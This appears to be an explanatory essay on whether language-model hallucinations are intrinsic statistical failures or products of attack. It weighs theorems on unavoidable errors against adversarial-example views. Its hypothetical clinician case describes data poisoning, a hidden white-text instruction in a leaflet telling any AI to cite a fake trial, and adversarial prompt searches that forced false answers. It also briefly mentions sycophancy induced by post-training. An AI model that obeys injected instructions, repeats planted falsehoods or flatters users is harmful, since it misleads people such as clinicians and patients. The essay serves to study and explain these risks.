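# Whether LLM hallucinations are attacks or intrinsic failures of generation

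## What counts as a fabrication, a failure and an attack

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent answers to almost any question, but some of those answers are false. They may describe a court case, a disease or a published paper that does not exist. Researchers call such outputs hallucinations, and they disagree about what kind of problem these are. Some see an intrinsic failure, meaning an error that arises from how developers train a model and how it generates text, with nobody trying to cause it. Others see a security problem, either because hallucinations resemble the doctored inputs that make image classifiers mislabel images, or because attackers can trigger hallucinations and profit from them. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good deal of it arises because "attack" and "intrinsic" each have more than one meaning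 in the literature.

### How a model produces a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

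These probabilities come from training. To make a base model, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the tokens that came next. This favours output that resembles the training text, and no step checks whether a sentence is true. Models can still get well-known facts right because people write them down many times and in the same form. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. An obscure person's birthday may appear in the training text once or never, but the model still computes a probability for every date. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Only the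 probabilities differ between the Einstein answer and the Kalai answer, since the same loop produces both without malfunctioning.

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, regardless of the order in which the model produces words. They don't blame generating one word at a time, which they observe people also do.

Post-training is the later stage of training that turns a base model, which continues text, into an assistant. Developers typically train the model on examples of good answers, then have people or other models compare its outputs, and adjust it towards the preferred ones. This removes some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions, and can teach abstention, which means declining to answer. But if raters like to hear that they are right, the model drifts towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense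 of the truth. Post-training can also disturb calibration, the match between a model's stated or internal confidence and how often it is right. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

Many chatbots now also search the web or read files that users upload. The software places this text in the same stream of tokens as the user's question and the developer's instructions, and the model continues the whole stream. The added text can correct errors in an answer or introduce them. Nothing in the stream reliably distinguishes text meant to inform the model from text meant to instruct it.

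### Hallucination, fabrication and the word "intrinsic"

A hallucination is a fluent model output that states something false or unsupported as if it were true. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something which does not exist, such as a paper, a case, a drug or an event. The wrong birthday is a hallucination but not a fabrication, because Kalai exists and has a birthday. When the same researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave the title of a dissertation he never wrote, one of them with a degree from Harvard in 2005, and these are fabrications. The US standards agency NIST prefers the word "confabulation" for false content stated confidently. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) records a complaint from commenters that "hallucination" and "fabrication" both attribute human traits to software.

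These definitions leave open what an output should be checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering would call it correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that calling any output a hallucination presupposes a reference for what is true and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict.

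The older literature judged outputs against the text supplied to the model, and its terms can mislead. It calls an output that contradicts that text an "intrinsic hallucination" and one that goes beyond it an "extrinsic hallucination". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, gives an example. A document states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

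Intrinsic *failure* is a claim about cause, and is unrelated to any of this. The title *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) is coherent because the attacks cause outputs that conflict with the supplied text, though it looks contradictory to anyone who takes "intrinsic" to mean "nobody caused it". A plainer name for such an output is "source-contradicting hallucination". *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) criticizes the rival terms "faithfulness" and "factuality" for a similar confusion between where an error comes from and the standard by which people judge it.

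### One invented study, four causes

A hypothetical clinician asks a chatbot whether melatonin prevents delirium after hip surgery. The chatbot says it does and cites the Penhallow trial, a nonexistent study of 412 patients in which the rate of delirium supposedly halved. This reply could have come about in at least four ways.

The clinician asked a plain question, and nobody interfered. The training text contained thousands of sentences that answer such questions with a surname, a patient count and an effect, and the model generated another sentence like them.

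The clinician asked, "What did the Penhallow trial find about melatonin?", after half-hearing the real surname at a conference and misremembering it. The question contains a false premise, an untrue assumption included by mistake or on purpose, and the model answered as if it were true. Bang and colleagues test for this by asking about things that do not exist. One of their examples asks for a description of Storyhouse, a made-up bookstore in Hong Kong, and the sample reply praises its unique collections.

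**Someone had planted a fake paper.** A seller of melatonin posted a bogus report of the Penhallow trial online, and the chatbot's developers swept it into the training text or the chatbot found it in a web search. Data poisoning is the name for planting false material where a model will train on it or retrieve it. (NIST uses the term more narrowly, for an adversary who compromises a training dataset.)

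The clinician gave the chatbot a product leaflet to read. Someone had hidden an instruction in it, in white type on a white background, telling any AI system to cite the Penhallow trial in support of melatonin. Prompt injection means putting instructions in what a model reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. NIST calls it indirect when the adversary works only through material that the chatbot is likely to retrieve.

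The clinician sees the same reply, word for word, in all four cases. The reply produced without interference is a spontaneous fabrication, which is one that answers an ordinary request. The planted paper and the hidden instruction produce induced fabrications, which someone brings about by shaping the prompt, the retrieved documents or the training data. The misremembered name also produces an induced fabrication, because the clinician's wording caused it, though unintentionally. The term "induced" describes how a fabrication came about and does not imply blame.

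A well-documented case resembles the planted paper. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, mentioned it in a few blogs and posted two fake papers on a preprint server, where papers appear without review. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* dates the first paper to 26 April 2024. She explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she had left clues: the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the methods section admitted that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Chatbots still picked up the disease. When a user described red or pink-hued eyelids, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and raised bixonimania only after the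 conversation had ruled those out. One AI tool put its prevalence at one person in 90,000. A peer-reviewed article then cited it as an emerging condition, which she thinks made the models even more likely to treat it as real.

Osmanovic Thunström emphasizes Common Crawl in her account, the archive of web pages on which developers train many models. But Straight Arrow News reports that the chatbots reacted almost at once, and training usually lags months behind the web, so live search probably contributed too. The experiment worked the way data poisoning does, but she did not want to hurt anyone and consulted physicians and patients to keep it harmless.

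Whether the planted paper leads to a "hallucination" depends on what the output is checked against. Bang and colleagues do not count an output as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, even when it is false. By that rule, a chatbot trained on the fake report would not be hallucinating if it repeated the report's claims about the Penhallow trial. The rule is sensible for a benchmark, which has to test the model and not the internet, but poor for a clinician, who needs to know whether the trial took place. A false output about something nonexistent therefore counts as a fabrication here, whoever made the thing up first.

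### Three things people mean by "attack"

In ordinary security usage, an attack is a deliberate, hostile act by someone who wants the system to misbehave or who profits when it does. Glossary entries collected by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, define an intentional threat as the possibility of an attack by "an intelligent entity", while an accidental threat covers human error, equipment malfunction and natural disaster. NIST's reference work on attacks against machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also assumes that a person is behind an attack. According to the OECD's summary (2026), the things it classifies include attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge.

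Machine-learning researchers also use "attack" for a kind of input. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, usually by a search procedure, so that a model gives a wrong output. The mathematical definition doesn't depend on who made the change or why. *LLM Lies* (2023) uses this sense when it proposes that hallucinations "could be another view of adversarial examples". Its experiments triggered false answers with altered prompts, some that kept the meaning of the original and some that were nonsense to a human reader. The association is older than chatbots. According to Liu and colleagues, the first work on hallucination in machine translation studied small changes to a sentence that made the translation lose its connection to the source. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) instead treats the hallucination as the adversarial input. It pairs each question with one correct and one hallucinated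 answer and has the model choose between them.

Finally, security writers use "attack" to mean the exploitation of an existing weakness. InterPARES Trust defines a vulnerability as a flaw in design, implementation or operation that someone could exploit, and the flaw exists whether or not anyone does. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Security in Large Language Models*, include hallucination in a survey of security risks on similar grounds. They acknowledge that people often discuss it as a matter of model behaviour, but contaminated training data can produce it, and adversaries can reach that data. Someone can also exploit a false output without having caused it. For example, if chatbots keep inventing the Penhallow trial unprompted, a trader who notices could make money by selling "Penhallow protocol" capsules.

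The clinician's four cases come out differently under each meaning.

| Cause of the invented trial | Hostile act? | Adversarial input? | Exploits an existing weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interfered | No | Disputed | Only if someone later profits from it |
| Misremembered name | No | Arguably: one wrong word changes the answer | No |
| Planted paper | Yes, if the aim is to mislead | No: the question is untouched | Yes |
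| Hidden instruction | Yes | Not in the strict sense: it is a plain command, not a slight change | Yes |

The weaknesses in the last column differ. A planted paper works because a model can draw on a false document as readily as on a true one. A hidden instruction works because the model receives commands and reading material in the same stream of tokens. The trader relies on the model's tendency to fill gaps with plausible detail, which a developer could eliminate without reducing the other two weaknesses.

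### Where the views part

A fabrication does not need an attacker, as the three wrong birthdays show. The serious versions of the attack view are instead that spontaneous and induced fabrications are the same mathematical phenomenon, or that the fabrications worth worrying about are the ones someone is trying to induce.

Whether better training can remove the fault is much less settled. *LLM Lies* calls hallucination a fundamental characteristic of language models. Kalai and colleagues hold that it is inevitable only for base models, and note that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know". Such a system would be little use to the clinician, so the practical question is how often people will accept "I don't know" as an answer. Abstention also would not help against a good forgery,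 because the planted paper would look like support even to a model that declined to answer without it.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) objects that the usual taxonomies classify the text and leave out the reader, although a false claim that a user notices and discounts differs from one that the user acts on. If the clinician looks for the Penhallow trial in a medical database and finds nothing, all four cases waste only a little time. If the clinician prescribes on the strength of the trial, the harm to the patient is the same whether or not an attacker caused the error. So for any single answer, harm seems to depend on how the false statement is used, not on its cause. Across many answers the cause matters again, because an attacker can choose the falsehood, target the question where it serves their purpose and repeat it, while spontaneous fabrications occur wherever the training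 text is thin.

A risk assessor needs different numbers for a hazard analysis, which studies how a system can cause harm with no attacker, and a threat model, which describes who might attack it and how, even when both cover the same chatbot. Suppose a hospital's staff ask the chatbot 10,000 questions a month and 1 per cent of the answers contain an invented study. That is 100 fabrications a month, and the assessor must then find out how many reach a patient. Now suppose an instruction hidden in a leaflet succeeds in 60 per cent of laboratory trials. To turn that figure into a monthly total, someone must estimate how often a doctored leaflet will turn up, which depends on who stands to gain from it.

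## The view that fabrication needs no attacker

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model fitted well to its training text will produce falsehoods even if every sentence in that text is true, nobody has planted anything in it, and users ask only the kinds of question it already contains. They also put a lower limit on how many falsehoods the model will produce.

A program can avoid false statements by answering "I don't know" to everything or by repeating training documents picked at random. But a base model has to estimate how probable each piece of text is, including text it has never encountered, and both programs do this very badly. A model that matched the true distribution of language exactly would also avoid errors, but it would need an impractical amount of training text.

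### Writing an answer and marking one

Kalai and colleagues derive their limit by comparing two tasks, writing text and judging it. They split all the plausible strings that a model might output into valid ones, V, and errors, E. They then define a test in which half the items are real training text, all of it valid, and half are picked at random from E. The task is to decide whether each item is valid.

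A base model can sit this test because it gives every string a probability. The rule is to answer "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. (If a model spread its output evenly over all the errors, each would have a probability of exactly 1/|E|.) The share of test items that the rule gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid". The share of the model's own generated outputs that are errors is err. For any base model, provided the training text is free of errors,

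err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid strings, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The proof is short. The rule can wrongly accept an error to which the model gives a high probability. Each such error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as often. The rule can also wrongly reject valid text to which the model gives a low probability. If a tenth of real text falls below the threshold, about a tenth of a calibrated model's output does too. Nearly all of that output must be errors, because there are only |V| valid strings and the model gives each one below the threshold a probability of at most 1/|E|.

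The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the term is 1/364, or 2/364 if "I don't know" also counts as valid. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, which makes the term large enough to cancel the rest of the bound, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

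δ is the gap between two percentages: the share of the model's own outputs that have a probability above the threshold, and the share of real text that does. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can estimate it by sampling both. It is usually small because of the way pretraining works. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the text that actually occurs. If δ were large, multiplying the probability of everything above the threshold by a common factor, and rescaling, would lower the penalty. Training that can make so simple an adjustment should end up making it. The condition is also a weak one, since even a model that gave every string the same probability would meet it.

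There is less direct evidence. OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 fit the argument, but they cover only multiple-choice questions. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that calibration over freely generated statements is a different quantity, which may be intractable to measure because any fact can be worded in so many ways.

To illustrate the bound, suppose the training text never mentions a certain man's birthday and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.73 per cent. The model's true error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73 per cent. Now suppose the model always gives the same wrong date. This bad calibration raises δ to 1 and lowers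 the bound to zero, but the model is still wrong every time.

Validity can be hard to judge because the model is too crude for the task, as well as because information is missing. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", or the same words about a man, such a model uses only "out of". It therefore can't distinguish the case that needs "her mind" from the one that needs "his mind", and must err at least half the time on the pair. A model that uses more of the preceding words can avoid this error. Model design also mattered when Kalai and colleagues asked chatbots how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly answered one. A better design would not supply a birthday missing from either model's training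 text.

### Facts that appear once

The birthday case goes back to an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala. They consider statements that no rule could predict, such as a post that someone named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain place last Tuesday. A good model of language should give such sentences a fair probability, because people write them. But almost any such sentence that a model makes up is false.

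How much of its output a model must make up depends on how much the training text leaves out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much is missing, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Among N samples drawn from any distribution, the share that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next sample will be something new. This works because a sample removed at random has no copy among the rest exactly when it occurred once. The share of samples that occurred once is therefore the rate at which a sample is new compared with all the others.

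Kalai and Vempala then argue that a calibrated model has to give unseen facts roughly the total probability that they have in real language. The model has no way to separate true unseen statements from false ones, because these facts follow no pattern, and false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods, and the rate of falsehood is at least about the share of facts seen only once in training. Their formal bound subtracts from that share the model's miscalibration, 7/√n for n training documents, and 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. The last term is negligible for lunches, but for birthdays it is 300/364, or 0.82, so the bound would be uninformative unless more than four-fifths of the facts appeared only once.

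The 2025 theorem repairs this and also allows for questions and for "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by N. |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, which is 364 for birthdays.

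Suppose the training text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, one for each of 200 people and eight for each of 100 celebrities. In the theorem, sr is a share of mentions, not of people, so it is 20 per cent here even though two-thirds of the people appear only once. If users' questions are drawn from the same distribution as the mentions, about one in five will concern someone the text leaves out. The model can only guess those birthdays, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it should err on roughly 20 per cent of all questions. The errors need not involve the 200 people who appear once, because a model can memorize their birthdays. Those 200 matter because their number indicates how many other people the text leaves out.

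With so few mentions, though, the theorem guarantees nothing. Its third term allows for bad luck in the sampling, and at N = 1,000 it is larger than any error rate could be. The guarantee becomes useful only as the numbers grow, with the singleton rate held at 20 per cent and δ at zero:

| Birthday mentions (N) | Allowance for wrong answers, 2/364 | Allowance for sampling | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
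|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 2.42 | None |
| 1 million | 0.005 | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.005 | 0.015 | 18.0% |

Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the errors that calibration requires. A perfectly calibrated model can memorize every answer in its training text and guess evenly among the possible answers for everyone else. With 100 million mentions in the training text, such a model would almost certainly err on no more than 20.1 per cent of questions. For facts of this kind, the singleton rate is therefore very close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

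Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for models to invent references, which are among the most notorious fabrications. Researchers list their papers on CVs and web pages, and rival indexes compete to include them, so almost every real paper appears several times in the training data. The invented Penhallow trial therefore needs another explanation. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a network may lack the capacity to store every title, however often it appears. The trial would then be a poor model's error, which the general bound covers, but the singleton count does not give a rate of invented citations.

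They also exempt arithmetic errors, because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. Hallucinations that contradict a supplied text are exempt too. These are avoidable in principle, because a program could check each output against the text and discard any that conflict with it. Even lunches are not wholly arbitrary. If many people ate the same thing every day, a model could learn their habits and would err less.

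### Giving up calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in Kalai and Vempala's setting even a badly calibrated base model can be sure of avoiding errors only if it never produces anything new. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it outputs a statement absent from its training data. Suppose there are a thousand unseen statements for every true one. Nothing distinguishes the unseen truths from the unseen falsehoods, so each unseen statement has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being true. Then, with 95 per cent probability, at least 98 per cent of the model's new output is false. More training data does not change that, as long as the model still innovates.

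This result is far too strong as a description of chatbots, which routinely write true sentences that nobody has written before. It is so strong because the framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, every statement absent from Wikipedia is a hallucination. The framework also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so a model cannot learn to add and then get a new sum right. The result is best read as one about arbitrary facts, like the singleton theorem, but it does not require the model to be calibrated.

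Das and Srivastava's experiment extends this view only a little. They trained very simple models, which predict each word from up to six preceding words, on 2,350 customer reviews. They labelled about 900 of the outputs themselves and had four language models act as judges. The rate of "hallucination" closely followed the rate of innovation, but the judges were deciding whether a text could be a review, and nobody checked whether anything in it was true. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for modern language models. They also suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

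### Wrong somewhere, or wrong often

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the much broader claim that any language model used as a general problem solver will inevitably hallucinate. In what they call a formal world, truth is a computable function that gives the right answer to every input, a model is another computable function, and a hallucination is any disagreement between the two.

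The argument, set out by Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, adapts Georg Cantor's proof that some infinities are larger than others. All the models in a given class are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, as are all possible questions. The truth is then defined so that the right answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. If infinitely many questions are reserved for each model instead of one, every model is wrong infinitely often. Their proof of this last step contains a slip, because the formula still assigns each model a single question, but Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove the step separately in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

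Mohsin and colleagues add an argument from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a language model were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could solve the halting problem by storing the right answers for those programs in a table and using the model for the rest. The model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. They consider this relevant in practice because users ask whether loops will terminate. But Turing's result rules out only a single method that works for all programs, and many individual loops are easy to settle. Their theorem also assumes the model can answer only "yes" or "no".

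The mathematics establishes that errors exist, but not that they are common. Mohsin and colleagues call hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional" because of the infinite version of the result, but that doesn't follow. A model that failed on every question longer than a million characters, and on no others, would be wrong infinitely often, and hardly anyone would notice. Suzuki and colleagues make this objection precise by proving that the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, even where infinitely many questions produce one. This requires enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long the questions will be. They conclude that where hallucination is a practical problem, the data or the algorithm is at fault, and the diagonal argument does not explain it.

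This seems right as a reply to Xu and colleagues, but it depends on how much data is "enough". Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about the structure of the truth, so a model cannot infer an answer that is missing from its training data. The data must then cover nearly every question that people will ask, which also makes the missing probability in Kalai and Vempala's theorem close to zero, so the two results agree. The errors in Kalai and Vempala's theorem arise because the training data are a finite sample of the real world. The sample is fair, so Suzuki and colleagues are mistaken in setting the theorem aside as a matter of training data that differ from the real world.

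Xu and his co-authors said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* that for any language model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". Their proof gives little indication of which part. It defines the truth as a function constructed to contradict each model in turn, and it doesn't show that the questions clinicians or lawyers ask involve such functions.

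For the same reason, the proof is little help in choosing remedies. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a corollary that no computable model can stop itself from hallucinating, and concludes that outside aids such as document retrieval and human review are indispensable. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, likewise offers a proof that hallucination is inevitable along with two "escape routes", one involving retrieval. Retrieval may well help, but a model joined to a search engine is still a computer program, so the diagonal argument applies to the pair too.

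### Breadth against validity

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) studied a program that is given only valid examples of an unknown language and gets no feedback on which of its outputs are mistakes. A "language" here is any set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences or all the true statements. E. M. Gold had shown in 1967 that such a program cannot, in general, identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved, as Das and Srivastava recount, that it can still learn to generate new strings that all belong to the language. So new output does not always include errors. The innovation result differs because Das and Srivastava assume that unseen facts have no patterns, while these languages have patterns that a program can exploit.

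The program may have to give up breadth. Kalai and colleagues summarize this work, together with a 2025 paper by Alkis Kalavasis and others, as showing that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid outputs or suffer mode collapse. Mode collapse means failing to produce the full range of valid outputs.

In a simple number puzzle, the hidden language consists of all the multiples of some whole number, and the examples so far are 12, 24 and 60. The hidden number must divide 12, so 36 and 48 must be valid. A program that outputs only multiples of 12 never errs, but it will never produce 15, which is valid if the hidden number is 3. Trying 15 risks an error, because the hidden number could be 4. More examples would eventually settle this puzzle, but the theorems concern families of languages in which the uncertainty never goes away.

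This is closer to the difficulty developers face than the diagonal argument is, because people want a chatbot that can talk about almost anything. But the trade-off, as summarized, implies that a model that keeps its breadth will produce some invalid output, without specifying how much. It also depends on the program getting no feedback about errors, which is no longer true once post-training begins. Kalai and colleagues mention a 2018 algorithm by Steve Hanneke and others that asks a judge, such as a person, whether its outputs are valid. It minimizes hallucinations with a reasonable amount of data, but needs an impractical amount of computation.

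### Whether "I don't know" is a way out

None of the statistical bounds apply to a model that abstains whenever it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues accept this, so they consider hallucination inevitable only for base models. Kalai and Vempala had already warned against taking their theorem as a proof of inevitability.

The bound does show that a base model would have to imitate its training text less closely to avoid errors. Suppose that 90 per cent of birthday questions in the training text are followed by an answer and 10 per cent by "I don't know". A model that always abstains makes no errors, but it gives "I don't know" every time instead of a tenth of the time, so δ is 0.9. Pretraining would push such a very bad imitation of the text back towards guessing.

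People who write "I don't know" are describing gaps in their own knowledge, so a base model does not learn from them when it should abstain. In the 2025 theorem, each question has a fixed rate of abstention, whatever the model has seen in training. The calibrated model from the upper limit copies that rate. Asked about someone its training text never mentions, it abstains 10 per cent of the time and invents a date the other 90 per cent.

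To abstain in the right places, a model needs a signal about gaps in its knowledge, and there is evidence that one exists. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's internal workings, from its token probabilities or by asking it further questions. In the birthday example, a model that used such a signal perfectly would answer about 80 per cent of the questions correctly and decline the rest. Post-training could teach a model to do this. Kalai and colleagues attribute post-training's limited success so far mainly to grading that rewards guessing.

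The disagreement over whether hallucination is "inevitable" is partly about whether abstaining counts as hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as a valid response, and they offer a database-and-calculator program as an example of a system that doesn't hallucinate. In Xu and colleagues' formal world, any output that differs from the right answer is a hallucination, so the same program would hallucinate almost constantly by answering "I don't know", though few users would call that hallucination.

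### What remains for an attacker to do

The singleton theorem holds when the training text contains no false statements and users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. A calibrated base model still makes errors in that setting, so fabrication does not need an attacker, at least for arbitrary facts that the text seldom mentions. For invented papers, the case rests more on observation and on the plausible but less exact idea of limited capacity.

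A hospital's risk assessor needs a measured hallucination rate for the finished chatbot, because the theorem cannot supply one. The 18 to 20 per cent in the birthday example applies to a base model, and post-training disturbs the calibration the bound depends on. A finished chatbot might do much better or, like the model that always gives the same wrong date, much worse.

A lower limit on errors also doesn't rule attackers out. They can add errors by breaking either of the theorem's two conditions. A planted document puts falsehoods into the training text, and a crafted prompt takes the model away from the questions it learned from. Kalai and colleagues use ordinary statistical names for both, "garbage in, garbage out" and "distribution shift", and one of the works they cite for the first is a study of deliberate data poisoning in medical models. Their mathematics has no term for intent,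 so a forged paper has the same effect on err as an honest mistake that appears equally often.

Guesses and planted falsehoods may still differ in how consistent they are. When a model guesses about something missing from its training text, its answers should vary, as the three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday did. A model should repeat a planted falsehood in much the same form each time, as happened with bixonimania. Consistency is only a clue, though, because models also repeat common misconceptions, and a badly calibrated model can settle on a single guess.

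## The view that hallucinations are adversarial examples

Kalai and colleagues treat crafted prompts as one more source of error, but Jia-Yu Yao and colleagues at Peking University begin their account of hallucinations with such prompts. In *LLM Lies*, they argue that hallucinations and adversarial examples are two views of one basic property of language models. To make an adversarial image, someone changes a few pixels so that a person still sees a cat but a classifier labels it a dog. Yao's team changes a few tokens of a question, hoping that a person will still read the same question but the model will answer it falsely.

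They define a hallucination very broadly. If T is the set of everything true, any output outside T is a hallucination, whatever the input. This would include a false sentence that a user asked for.

### A theorem about one attention block

Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from different parts of its input. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attention block multiplies each embedding by a fixed matrix, W_V, to get a "value", and outputs a weighted average of these values. The output at position i is

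o_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_V · e_j

where e_j is the embedding of token j and A_ij is its weight. The weights depend on the input, but for each position they add up to 1.

According to the theorem, anyone who can change the embeddings freely can make the block produce any output. The proof takes a target token with embedding e_t and adds e_t − e_j to each input embedding e_j, so that every embedding becomes e_t. The block then averages identical values, so it outputs W_V · e_t whatever the attention weights are. Yao and colleagues conclude that changing the input can produce "any rational or irrational response" from a language model.

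The algebra is correct, but it doesn't support such a broad conclusion. An adversarial example changes the input slightly, but the proof replaces the whole question with the target in every position. The same substitution produces a true output as easily as a false one, so the theorem has nothing to do with truth. It shows only that the block's output depends on its input, which is also true of a pocket calculator. A real model also has many attention blocks, with other kinds of layer between them.

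The researchers also tested a whole model, the small, open Vicuna-7B. They started from random embeddings and adjusted them until the model produced a chosen token, which worked for 99.86 per cent of the roughly 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. They also built a pattern of attention outputs that led the model to state that Donald Trump won the 2020 election, then adjusted an input until it reproduced both the pattern and the sentence. This kind of control therefore extends well beyond one block. But the adjusted embeddings need not match any real tokens, and no user could type them.

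### Choosing the false answer in advance

For attacks that use real tokens, Yao and colleagues collected common-sense questions about politics, history, literature, geography and science, and recorded the model's correct answers. They made each answer false by replacing its subject, verb or object, for example by naming Barry Diller as the founder of Apple. A search procedure then replaced tokens in the prompt, using the model's internals to estimate which replacements would make the false answer more probable. The search started either from the real question, with a limit on how many tokens it could change, or from random tokens, with no requirement that the prompt make sense. People judged whether the model's reply matched the intended false answer.

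| Model | Altered question | Meaningless string |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 92.31% | 80.77% |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 53.85% | 30.77% |

The paper doesn't give the number of questions, but all of its success rates are multiples of 1/26, so there were probably 26. If so, 30.77 per cent is eight questions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 50 per cent. When the researchers lengthened the meaningless strings for LLaMA2 from 20 tokens to 30, which gave the search more options, success rose from 30.77 to 65.38 per cent. The success rates therefore depend on the search as well as on how vulnerable the model is.

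The altered questions often lost their meaning. The researchers had no reliable way to measure meaning, so they limited the number of changed tokens. Some altered questions look like misspellings of the original, while others are unrecognizable. In many of them, the search had inserted part of the target answer. When the target was "Barry Diller", for instance, it inserted "Barry". A question that contains the wrong person's name is close to a question with a false premise. A model that accepts such a question has a real fault, but a different one from inventing a name unprompted.

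### Sufficient and necessary

These experiments show that altering a question is enough to produce a hallucination, but not that every hallucination comes from an altered input. The three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday already rule that out. *LLM Lies* contains another counterexample, apparently by accident. LLaMA2 answered "the South Pole" to an unaltered question about which landmark at zero degrees latitude divides the Earth into northern and southern hemispheres.

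Apart from that one, the attacks targeted questions that the models had answered correctly. The search had to override a fact the model had learned, whereas the statistical bound concerns facts that it never learned. Fixing one fault may not fix the other. If a model gave the same answer to every wording of a question, nobody could make it name the wrong founder of Apple by rewording the question. But it would still lack an obscure person's birthday, and it might give the same wrong date every time. Conversely, a model that always abstained when it lacked a fact might still give wrong answers about facts it had learned when someone garbled the question.

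The best reply for Yao's team is that their claim concerns a fragility that both kinds of error reveal, and that they never claimed someone had tampered with every question. A language model turns any input into a fluent continuation, true or not. Vicuna responded to many of the meaningless strings with confident, well-formed sentences, where a person would have been baffled. On this reading, a plain question about an obscure fact and a doctored question about a famous one both make a false continuation more probable than the true one, and an attack is an efficient way to find inputs that do this.

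This is plausible, and nothing in Kalai and colleagues' mathematics contradicts it. But the same process also produces the model's true answers, so it can't be used to predict when the model will be wrong. Two faults can also share a general cause and still need separate repairs, as bald tyres and failed brakes do, even though both cause crashes only because cars move.

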